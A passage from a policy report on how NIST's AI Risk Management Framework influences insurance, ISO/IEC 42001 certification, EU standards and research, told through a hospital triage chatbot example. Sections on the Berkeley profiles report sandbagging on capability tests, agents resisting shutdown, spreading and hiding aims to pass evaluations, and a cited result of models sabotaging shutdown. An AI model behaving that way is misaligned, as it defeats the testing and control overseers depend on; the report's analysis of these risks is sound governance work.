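If the insurer can verify the lower risk, the vendor saves $3,750 a year. If following the framework costs $2,000 a year, an audit costing more than the remaining $1,750 would wipe out the benefit. If the insurer cannot verify the risk, every vendor pays $13,500, so a careful vendor gets no discount and partly subsidises careless ones.

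An insurer with no claims history for medical chatbots may also increase the loading. Even if the insurer recognises the careful vendor's lower risk, that vendor pays $15,000 at a loading of 2, as much as the careless vendor paid at 1.5. A vendor gets a discount for following the framework only if doing so reduces claims and the insurer has data showing by how much.

### The standard AI exclusions

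An insurer can also avoid the pricing problem by refusing to cover AI. Many US policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. Verisk wrote exclusions for generative AI after insurers asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurers have been able to add them to general liability policies since January 2026. There are three main versions:

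- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel).
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by products and completed work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, uses broad wording to withdraw cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The form makes no exception for a company that tests its system, has a person review the output or follows the AI RMF.

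Insurers have moved quickly to make these exclusions available. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The count covers regulatory filings, not policies, despite the second article's title. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it.

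If the vendor's policy includes CG 40 47, its insurer can reject a claim over the man's heart attack because the injury arose out of generative AI. The vendor would then need cover under another policy. If its policy doesn't mention AI, the vendor and insurer may argue over whether the general wording covers the loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

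Business policies usually last a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the price, require a new safeguard or add an exclusion. The vendor could use the incident log and test reports it made under the AI RMF to argue for better terms, but only if it notices the change. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the filings support her view that exclusions are spreading.

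### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that the British insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September 2026. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes a wider shift among certain British insurers towards policy wording that states what they cover, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions. An insurer that covers AI has more reason than one that excludes it to ask about a customer's safeguards.

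An insurer may assess an AI system itself rather than ask whether the company follows the AI RMF. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and bases its cover on a technical assessment of the particular system. An insurer can use a measured error rate directly to calculate a premium, which it cannot do with a company's statement that it follows a framework.

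AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The standard is meant to connect general frameworks with technical testing, and has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Certified companies undergo a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, AIUC-1 "operationalizes and extends" the AI RMF, along with ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and two catalogues of security threats.

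AIUC-1 takes general aims, such as managing security and accountability, from the AI RMF and adds testable requirements and a certificate. Because it draws on several sources, its spread is only partial evidence of NIST's influence.

In August 2026 Lovable, a Swedish company whose software writes code for its users, became the first coding-agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market in London, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). A Swedish company and London underwriters are therefore relying on an American standard that draws on NIST's work. This is stronger evidence of international spread than a questionnaire that merely mentions the AI RMF, but one certificate is limited evidence about the market as a whole. The start-up behind AIUC-1 also profits from demand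 for certificates, so claims data will be a better test of the standard than the number of certificates.

Verisk's exclusions may spread abroad faster. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian report, describes Verisk's templates as widely accepted industry standards and says that most insurers worldwide use the company's expertise on policy wording. If foreign insurers copy the exclusions, an American document will shape how they treat AI, but it will give their customers no reason to adopt the AI RMF.

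### The regulators' model bulletin

American insurance regulators mention the AI RMF in guidance on insurers' own use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and many states have since issued it. The bulletin tells insurers to maintain a written programme for the AI they use in work such as setting prices and handling claims. They may base the programme on the AI RMF but don't have to.

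The software vendor Monitaur reports that the association has also been piloting a tool for evaluating insurers' AI, with a nationwide rollout planned for November 2026. Examiners could therefore ask an insurer how it governs a model that rejects claims, but they would not ask whether its customers follow the AI RMF. Insurers that learn the framework for their own purposes may later use it to assess customers, though the bulletin does not require this.

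### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because insurers also had to price a new technical risk using questionnaires and little claims history. Their premiums at first did little to reward good security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied cyber policies filed with US regulators and reported in 2019 that many used flat rates, and that only the more sophisticated ones adjusted premiums for specific security controls. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than its supporters had hoped. Competition was part of the problem, because an insurer that asked difficult questions could lose customers to one that asked fewer.

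When ransomware claims rose in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies without multifactor authentication or secure backups. Some companies adopted these measures to get insurance. It is harder to establish how many attacks this prevented, because companies were also reacting to news of ransomware and to pressure from regulators and customers.

Insurers had the most influence when they demanded a few specific controls that plausibly reduced claims. The AI RMF contains few requirements that specific, so insurers that want similar influence over AI will probably choose their own short list of safeguards. They may not be able to reuse the cyber controls. Kenneally, who sells an alternative, estimates that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents.

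### Correlated and catastrophic losses

Insurers can handle many separate accidents more easily than one failure that affects all their customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 chatbot vendors, each with a 1 per cent chance every year of a $1 million claim. It expects 10 claims a year and collects $15 million in premiums, 1.5 times its expected losses. If the claims are independent, the premiums cover them in about 19 years out of 20, and more than 20 claims occur in fewer than 1 year in 500.

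Now suppose that all 1,000 vendors rent the same language model, and that once a century an update makes every chatbot miss heart attacks. Each vendor still has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a claim, so the expected loss hasn't changed. But in the year of the faulty update, the insurer owes $1 billion. A vendor that follows the AI RMF might notice the fault sooner because it monitors the underlying model, but it cannot repair a model that belongs to another company.

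Insurers can limit such losses by capping payments, buying reinsurance or excluding the event. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most severe state-backed cyberattacks. Similar exclusions for AI would protect insurers from insolvency but also remove their financial reason to demand better safeguards against the largest failures.

Catastrophic risks from frontier models are even harder to insure. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Insurers have no history of such incidents on which to base premiums. The developer may also be unable to pay for the damage. A company worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, whether it causes $3 billion or $300 billion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit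 gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even if it has an insurance policy with a $100 million limit.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, operators of large reactors must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The act also caps their total liability. This system can pay for much larger accidents than one operator's policy could, but it works because Congress made participation compulsory.

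## Certification and audit

Customers and insurers can ask for an outside audit instead of relying on a company's own claims. NIST offers no certificate for the AI RMF, so companies that want to be certified usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe now have another standard to follow, EN 18286, which European standards bodies wrote for the EU's AI Act.

### Private AI RMF attestations

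Certification needs requirements that an organisation can fail to meet, and the AI RMF sets none. Consultants and accounting firms still sell assessments against it, and some call the resulting letter or report an "AI RMF attestation". These documents have no common form, so their value depends on what the assessing firm did.

In the simplest version, a consultant interviews staff, reads policies and scores the company on each subcategory, using the consultant's own scale. A stricter version follows the accounting profession's rules. The company makes a written claim about its practices, and an independent accountant examines the evidence and gives an opinion. American professional standards require the criteria for such an opinion to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Few of NIST's subcategories are measurable as they stand, so someone has to make them specific first. For example,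 the vendor of the triage chatbot might promise to retest it every month on 1,000 old messages. The accountant can then check whether the vendor kept a promise that the vendor itself chose.

An attestation can therefore show that policies existed on a certain date, that tests took place and that a named manager approved the results, but not that the vendor met the same standard as its competitors, since each may have used different criteria. NIST does not check the assessors either. A hospital that receives an attestation should ask for the full report and check which systems, subcategories and period it covers, and who set the criteria.

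### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, as CEPA, a think tank, explains. Private certification bodies audit the companies, which pay them. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers in turn. The German certifier DQS says its American accreditor, ANAB, assessed its competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its audits. Accreditors recognise one another's work through an international organisation. Until 1 January 2026 this was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose archived page *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) records that it ceased operations on that date. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced it.

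The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. If the chatbot vendor applies, it goes through these steps:

1. The vendor and the certifier agree on the scope, meaning the parts of the business and the AI services that the certificate will cover.
2. In the stage 1 audit, the auditor reads the vendor's documents, such as its AI policy and risk assessment, and decides whether it is ready for a full audit.
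3. In the stage 2 audit, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to find out whether the vendor does what the documents describe.
4. The vendor corrects any major failures. For minor ones, it can submit a plan.
5. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certificate usually lasts three years, after which the vendor needs a new full audit.

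ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for the competence and rigour of certifiers that audit AI (ISO, 2025). It does so because an auditor who can check a factory's quality records may not know what a good test of a language model looks like. The first certificates predate these rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers. Customers of other AWS services would have had to ask whether the certificate covered those services.

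Accreditation is optional, so a company can buy a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has checked. Customers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, an online database that IAF (2025) promoted as a way to verify suppliers.

### What the audit covers of the AI RMF

NIST has posted a crosswalk that matches each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Every subcategory has at least one counterpart, but some of the matches are much closer than others:

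| AI RMF outcome | Counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 | What an audit is likely to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Leadership, AI policy and management reviews | Whether executives reviewed the risks and what they decided |
| Manage 1.3: the organisation plans its response to serious risks | Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment | Whether a plan exists and staff follow it |
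| Measure 2.6: the system is demonstrably safe and within the risk tolerance | Event logs, monitoring, validation and risk assessment | Whether tests took place, but not whether the system is safe enough |
| Measure 2.7: the organisation evaluates security and resilience | Seven items, such as staff roles and data for development | Little about security, since none of the seven is a security test |
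| Measure 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias | Assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society | Whether the company considered bias, but not necessarily whether it tested for it |
| Manage 2.1: the organisation considers alternatives that don't use AI | Provision and documentation of resources | Probably nothing about alternatives |

The audit is strongest on responsibilities, training and procedures for handling risk, and weakest on measurements. Auditors could also overlook whether the hospital's patients would be better off with more nurses on the telephone than with the triage chatbot.

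Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must follow its main clauses, but they can exclude controls listed in an annex, of which Dhiman counts 38, if they justify each exclusion in a document called a statement of applicability. By a simple count, 34 of the 72 subcategories in the crosswalk match only these optional controls or the guidance on them. A customer that wants to use the certificate as evidence for the AI RMF therefore also needs the statement of applicability.

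The crosswalk lists Govern 5.2 twice and labels item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, so its item numbers are worth checking against the published standard.

### Certifying a company and certifying a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, not whether a particular model is safe. The certifier Bureau Veritas, in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, describes it as verification that an organisation "has established effective processes to govern AI responsibly". ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product, because customers might think the certifier had tested the product.

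As under the AI RMF, the company sets its own limits. The auditor can confirm that the chatbot vendor chose a maximum miss rate, tested the chatbot against it and had the right person approve the result. But vendors with limits of 1 per cent and 10 per cent could both get certificates.

The vendor's certificate also does not cover how another company trained the underlying language model. If that company updates its model a month after the audit and the chatbot's miss rate rises from 4 to 9 per cent, the certificate remains valid, and the auditor may not return for another 11 months. Supporters of management standards can reply that a management system is useful in this case, because a test result applies to only one version of a model, whereas a vendor with good procedures would retest the chatbot after the update and switch it off. This is a good reason to want both the certificate and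 the test results.

An auditor could verify that a frontier AI developer has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but finding out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon requires testing it.

### The number of certificates

The best available estimate is about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026. It comes from NovelVista, a training company that cites "industry compilations" and notes that ISO keeps no official total. Explore Agentic, an anonymous web glossary, gives a count of just over 100 for January 2026. If both figures are right, the number more than tripled in about half a year, but the two sources may have counted differently. Neither source is strong, and there seems to be no reliable breakdown by country.

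Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO's annual survey would normally be the better source because it counts certificates from accredited certifiers. It found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and about 1.47 million for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. If the estimate of 350 is roughly right, information security certificates outnumber AI certificates by more than 270 to 1.

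This gap exists partly because ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 only in December 2023. The number of certifiers is growing, and BSI, the British certifier, has called the market "crowded". But the number of certified organisations is a poor measure of how much AI the audits cover, because one certificate may cover a cloud service with many thousands of customers and another a single product that hardly anyone uses.

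### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms, which harmonised standards translate into technical specifications. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* describes how these standards are made. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations for a standard, a committee of experts drafts it, and the Commission reviews the draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

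A system that complies with such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the system, but they have to prove that it does not comply.

Suppose the vendor sells its triage chatbot to a hospital in Munich. The Act treats emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the vendor will have to meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. If it follows harmonised standards on these points, a German regulator that doubts its compliance bears the burden of proof. If it follows the AI RMF instead, its test reports and impact assessments may be useful evidence, but the vendor has to show that it meets each requirement.

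*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. NIST's AI RMF is such a document, so it would not qualify even if a European committee adopted its text unchanged.

### EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for making sure that their products comply with the law. EN 18286 describes how to build one. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft in October 2025 and approved the standard in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system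 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, so it is now a harmonised standard.

The legal benefit of EN 18286 may be narrower than that status suggests. In its 2025 request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system, but EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, which sets requirements for the provider. Other standards, on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, are still to come. The Munich vendor could comply fully with EN 18286 and still have to prove, without a standard to rely on, that its chatbot is accurate enough.

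The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the late arrival of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

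On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). NIST drafted the AI RMF more openly.

### Why Europe did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

European standards organisations prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, valid from April 2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that its requirements are the same as in the 2023 original. But the EVS catalogue lists no EU law that the European edition supports, whereas its entry for EN 18286 names the AI Act.

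The main objection, made in the Joint Research Centre's brief, is that ISO's work on AI tends to protect organisations' objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. These can conflict. For example, a lender's software might wrongly reject one creditworthy applicant in 50. If the lost business is worth less than better software would cost, the lender may reasonably accept the risk to its own objectives. The rejected applicants bear a different risk, and under the Act the lender's profits do not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

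This objection is fair but slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which does require companies to assess how their systems affect individuals and society. The stronger argument is that the standard then lets the company decide which risks to accept, much as the AI RMF does, while a provider under the AI Act has to meet legal requirements whatever its own risk tolerance.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, while EN 18286 applies to providers that put AI systems on the European market. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. It has clauses on changing a system after its release, monitoring it on the market and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An annex shows which clauses correspond to those in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard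 can reuse some of its work but has to fill the gaps.

### International certificates and the American text

Certification mostly replaces the AI RMF with an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer in Seoul can accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without reading any NIST document. American institutions contribute to this, since AWS chose the ISO certificate and ANAB accredits foreign certifiers to issue it. The draft European standard EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, but none for the AI RMF.

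Some of NIST's ideas may reach auditors anyway, through the American experts on SC 42. But the overlap in the crosswalk is weak evidence of borrowing. ISO published its standard 11 months after the AI RMF, less time than it normally needs to write one, so the two groups probably worked in parallel.

The AI RMF is still useful as free preparation for an audit. A chatbot vendor could work through it, discover that it has no inventory of its AI systems or no plan for a supplier's failure, and fix this before paying an auditor. The great majority of organisations, which have no AI certificate, can also use it. However, a company could fail an audit on NIST's wording only if SC 42 or a European committee turned that wording into requirements.

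## Research, teaching and professional training

An auditor who certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 may have studied the AI RMF at university or for a professional exam, even though a company can get the certificate without consulting the framework. Researchers also base their own guidance on it. The most substantial work comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, which has extended the framework to dangers such as AI systems that deceive their testers. There is much less evidence on how many researchers use the AI RMF, or how widely it is taught outside the United States.

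### Why researchers borrow the framework

Researchers who study the risks of a new technology need a list of things to check, and the AI RMF provides a free one. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (2024) analyses sensors using NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI rather than the OECD's or consultancies' frameworks, because NIST's framework is customisable and not tied to one field. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses the AI RMF because NIST is prominent and developed the text through a long consultation.

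If a lecturer in Warsaw assigns the sensor paper and one of the students later writes an audit checklist for a Polish ministry, the checklist may use NIST's seven characteristics even though nobody at the ministry decided to adopt the AI RMF. But the student may remember that a system should be fair and forget the subcategory on evaluating fairness, so the checklist may require a promise of fairness instead of a test.

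*The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a glossary that Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues compiled for NIST, is meant to give people who use the AI RMF a common vocabulary.

Researchers' use of the same terms as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is weak evidence of NIST's influence. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms drawn from the framework, such as "robustness" and "privacy". About 14 per cent had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. All these papers predate the framework, so NIST adopted words that researchers were already using.

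Researchers also use the words differently. Probasco and colleagues reviewed the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" inside a model, and about a third dealt with racial or gender bias. Roughly half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a building site. Two auditors could therefore both report that they had checked the hospital's triage chatbot for bias after doing different work.

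### Berkeley's taxonomy of trustworthiness

CLTC published a taxonomy of trustworthiness in early 2023 to accompany the new AI RMF. According to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, Jessica Newman of CLTC developed it over a year from papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop.

The taxonomy divides NIST's characteristics into 150 properties across seven stages of a system's life. Jacob Eli Jimenez, who built an online study guide to it, counts 61 properties in planning and design, 13 in collecting and processing data, and 14 in building and using the model. The guide's companion database, the *AI Trustworthiness Property Library*, lists questions to consider and the relevant AI RMF subcategories for each property.

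The taxonomy mostly adds detail and guidance on timing. The hospital could use the planning questions before it signs a contract for the chatbot, when choosing another vendor is still cheap. NIST lists the taxonomy among its crosswalks but does not endorse it.

### A profile for general-purpose AI

CLTC began its work on advanced risks while NIST was still drafting the AI RMF. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offered recommendations on catastrophic risks in case NIST lacked the resources to write in-depth guidance itself. CLTC followed it with a full profile in 2023.

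Version 1.1 of that profile, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, is mainly for developers of the largest models. It covers models that a developer keeps for internal use as well as those it sells. The profile follows NIST's subcategories but makes some of them much more specific:

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | What the Berkeley profile adds |
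|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | A documented risk tolerance | Thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| Map 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each impact | A check for catastrophic factors, such as help with weapons, failures in many sectors at once, deception and loss of control |
| Measure 1.1 | Metrics, starting with the most significant risks | Red teams that look for dangerous capabilities |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether to proceed | A new decision before each major stage of development or investment |
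| Manage 2.4 | A way to switch the system off | Staged release before a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards |

The profile also covers sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the model recognises the test and gives poor answers, the developer may conclude that the model is safe to release. NIST's Measure function depends on test results, so sandbagging affects much more than one subcategory.

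The profile shifts some responsibility from users of AI to developers. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) classifies the AI RMF as "strongly downstream" because it addresses organisations that deploy AI and lets them apply the framework according to their own needs and risk tolerance. Barrett and colleagues say that whoever has substantially better information or capability for a task should take responsibility for it. For example, a hospital can test its chatbot on old patient messages, but it cannot inspect the data another company used to train the underlying model.

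The profile is voluntary, and developers still set their own thresholds. Barrett and colleagues describe it as part of "soft law", meaning norms that companies have incentives to follow and regulators can draw on. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team argued that standards for general-purpose models should be mandatory and enforceable by regulators.

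Comparing the profile with developers' practices would not easily show its influence on them, because the guidance is based partly on existing practice at DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Developers of large models also commented on it. If OpenAI's procedures resemble the profile, that may be because the guidance drew on them.

Version 1.1 of Berkeley's guidance in turn includes actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile, which came out after the first version. A companion document matches the guidance to ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's AI Act, making it easier to use in Europe.

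### A profile for AI agents

In February 2026 CLTC published a separate profile for AI agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where the user only observes. For the top two levels, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and managed permissions.

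The profile covers several dangers that the AI RMF does not discuss. An agent might spread to other computers and acquire resources, resist shutdown, or hide its aims in order to pass an evaluation. Agents that are safe on their own may also cause harm together, for example when one repeats another's false statement as fact. The profile recommends treating an agent as untrusted and confining it to a restricted environment if people cannot follow its reasoning well enough.

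Suppose the triage vendor turns its chatbot into an agent that books appointments and has a second agent manage the doctors' calendars. If a nurse switches off the first agent, the second may keep cancelling appointments. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile overlooks this problem. The paper calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but says the profile's human checkpoints come too late. It also says the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown 79 times out of 100, but doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would keep working against such an agent.

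The objection about shutdown is persuasive. The objection about checkpoints is too broad, because the profile also calls for checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out and human approval of its external communications, according to PPC Land. The Stanford article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, so it is not a neutral review.

CLTC acknowledges that methods for measuring deception and emergent behaviour are underdeveloped. It also warns that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models, and that competition may lead companies to neglect the work.

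### Adaptations outside the United States

Canada has no general AI law, so companies there face a mix of federal and provincial rules. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, keeps the AI RMF's four functions and seven characteristics and attaches Canadian requirements to them. For example, a high-impact system needs peer review under federal rules and an enhanced privacy assessment in Quebec. Etemad's catalogue of controls grew from 31 in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026.

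The Canadian version draws on NIST's text much more directly than a crosswalk does. But Uruguay's government promoted its version of the Cybersecurity Framework, whereas Etemad works for a private company, Scitus Solutions, and demonstrates the Canadian version only on illustrative cases.

Other researchers treat the AI RMF as one source among many. In *Global AI Governance Overview* (2026), Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, who have ties to universities in Poland and Texas, analyse more than 40 documents, most of them laws. They complain that risk assessment frameworks have detailed structures but too little operational guidance. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) combines the documents needed for the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act in a single scheme for intelligent transport systems. A European company that used it could produce the AI RMF documents as a by-product of complying with EU law.

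### Citations and a sample of 13 papers

There seems to be no study of citations of NIST's AI RMF by year or country, or of how they compare with citations of the EU's AI Act or ISO standards. Paperguide, an online index of research papers, showed 454 citations of the framework under one record and 49 under a duplicate. The total is between 454 and 503, depending on how many papers appear under both records, and it leaves out work that Paperguide does not cover.

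The closest substitute for a comparison of citations, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), analysed publications in the Web of Science database. It found little research on governing the systems that the Act regulates, compared with AI research as a whole. It did not count citations of the Act or the AI RMF, so its results cannot show which has more academic influence.

In a small sample of 13 papers that cite the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, seven only mention or describe it, four apply it, one tests it and one criticises it, judging by the passages that discuss it. The sample comes from a search for "NIST AI Risk Management Framework" in late 2026 on arXiv, an open archive of research papers. It combines the top eight results for all years with the top eight since June 2026, and three papers were on both lists.

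Several of the seven use the AI RMF as background for a technical proposal. *CENTRY* (2026) presents a statistical model that estimates risk from a system's behaviour, which, according to the paper, NIST's framework does not do. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) and *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) also offer ways to implement goals that NIST leaves open. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a test of justice to use alongside the four functions. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) and *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) summarise the framework, and Wang compares it with other countries' texts.

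The four works that apply NIST's AI RMF are the sensor study, the paper on frontier risks, Berkeley's 2022 guidance and Dhiman's attempt to combine the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. The one that criticizes it, *Affirmative safety* (2024), objects that companies can ignore the framework and that NIST does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Only *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) tests the framework, which it examines from the perspective of different roles.

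The sample is too small and too weighted towards recent work to give reliable proportions. arXiv also has far more computer science than law or medicine, where researchers may use the framework differently. Still, the sample shows that not all of the 454 citations are applications of the framework.

### Courses and credentials

Professional exams and courses reach people who are likely to apply the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) at work. IAPP, the privacy association, launched its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential in 2024. The syllabus covers the AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and ISO standards, and candidates can take the exam outside the United States. PECB, a training company in Montreal, sells a course for AI risk managers that also draws on the AI RMF and the AI Act.

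A compliance officer in Lisbon who takes the IAPP exam to prepare for the AI Act will also learn NIST's four functions. The officer may later use them to organise the company's work, but the company must follow the Act where the two differ. Holding the credential does not show that the officer's employer manages its AI well.

There is no reliable count of people outside the United States who have learned the AI RMF this way, or of foreign universities that teach it. NIST published a Japanese translation in 2024, which makes the framework easier to teach in Japan but does not show that anyone there teaches it. Courses on ISO/IEC 42001 compete for the same students and are more useful to those who want to audit companies for certification.

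Lecturers abroad can continue to assign version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework after NIST changes it. They can also continue to assign the Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI, which has a section on Govern 3, the category on diversity that NIST may delete. Their students may therefore learn a framework that American agencies no longer use.

### Research funding

NIST helps pay for research on its own framework. With the National Science Foundation, it funds the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), a group of universities led by the University of Maryland that began in 2023 with a $20 million grant. TRAILS supported the paper *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, whose title suggests that the funding did not prevent criticism. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of NIST or the foundation.

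Funding can still influence which subjects researchers choose. A university team with a NIST grant has more reason to study the AI RMF than ISO/IEC 42001, which could increase the framework's citations even if no more companies used it. Dhiman, who compares both documents with the AI Act, reports no funding from any organisation with a direct stake in the three, but one paper cannot show how large this effect is.

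## How many organisations use the framework

No reliable figure exists for the share of organisations that use the AI RMF, even in the United States. Published survey results range from 26 to 49 per cent. Most respondents work on AI governance, audit or privacy, often at large companies, and the questions differed slightly between surveys.

### Aware, influenced, aligned or implemented

Suppose the risk manager at the hospital with the triage chatbot has read the AI RMF and borrowed its idea of a written risk tolerance. A consultant has matched the hospital's AI policy to the Govern function, but nobody has worked through Measure or Manage. The hospital could truthfully say that it is aware of the framework, has been influenced by it and is perhaps aligned with it, but not that it has implemented it.

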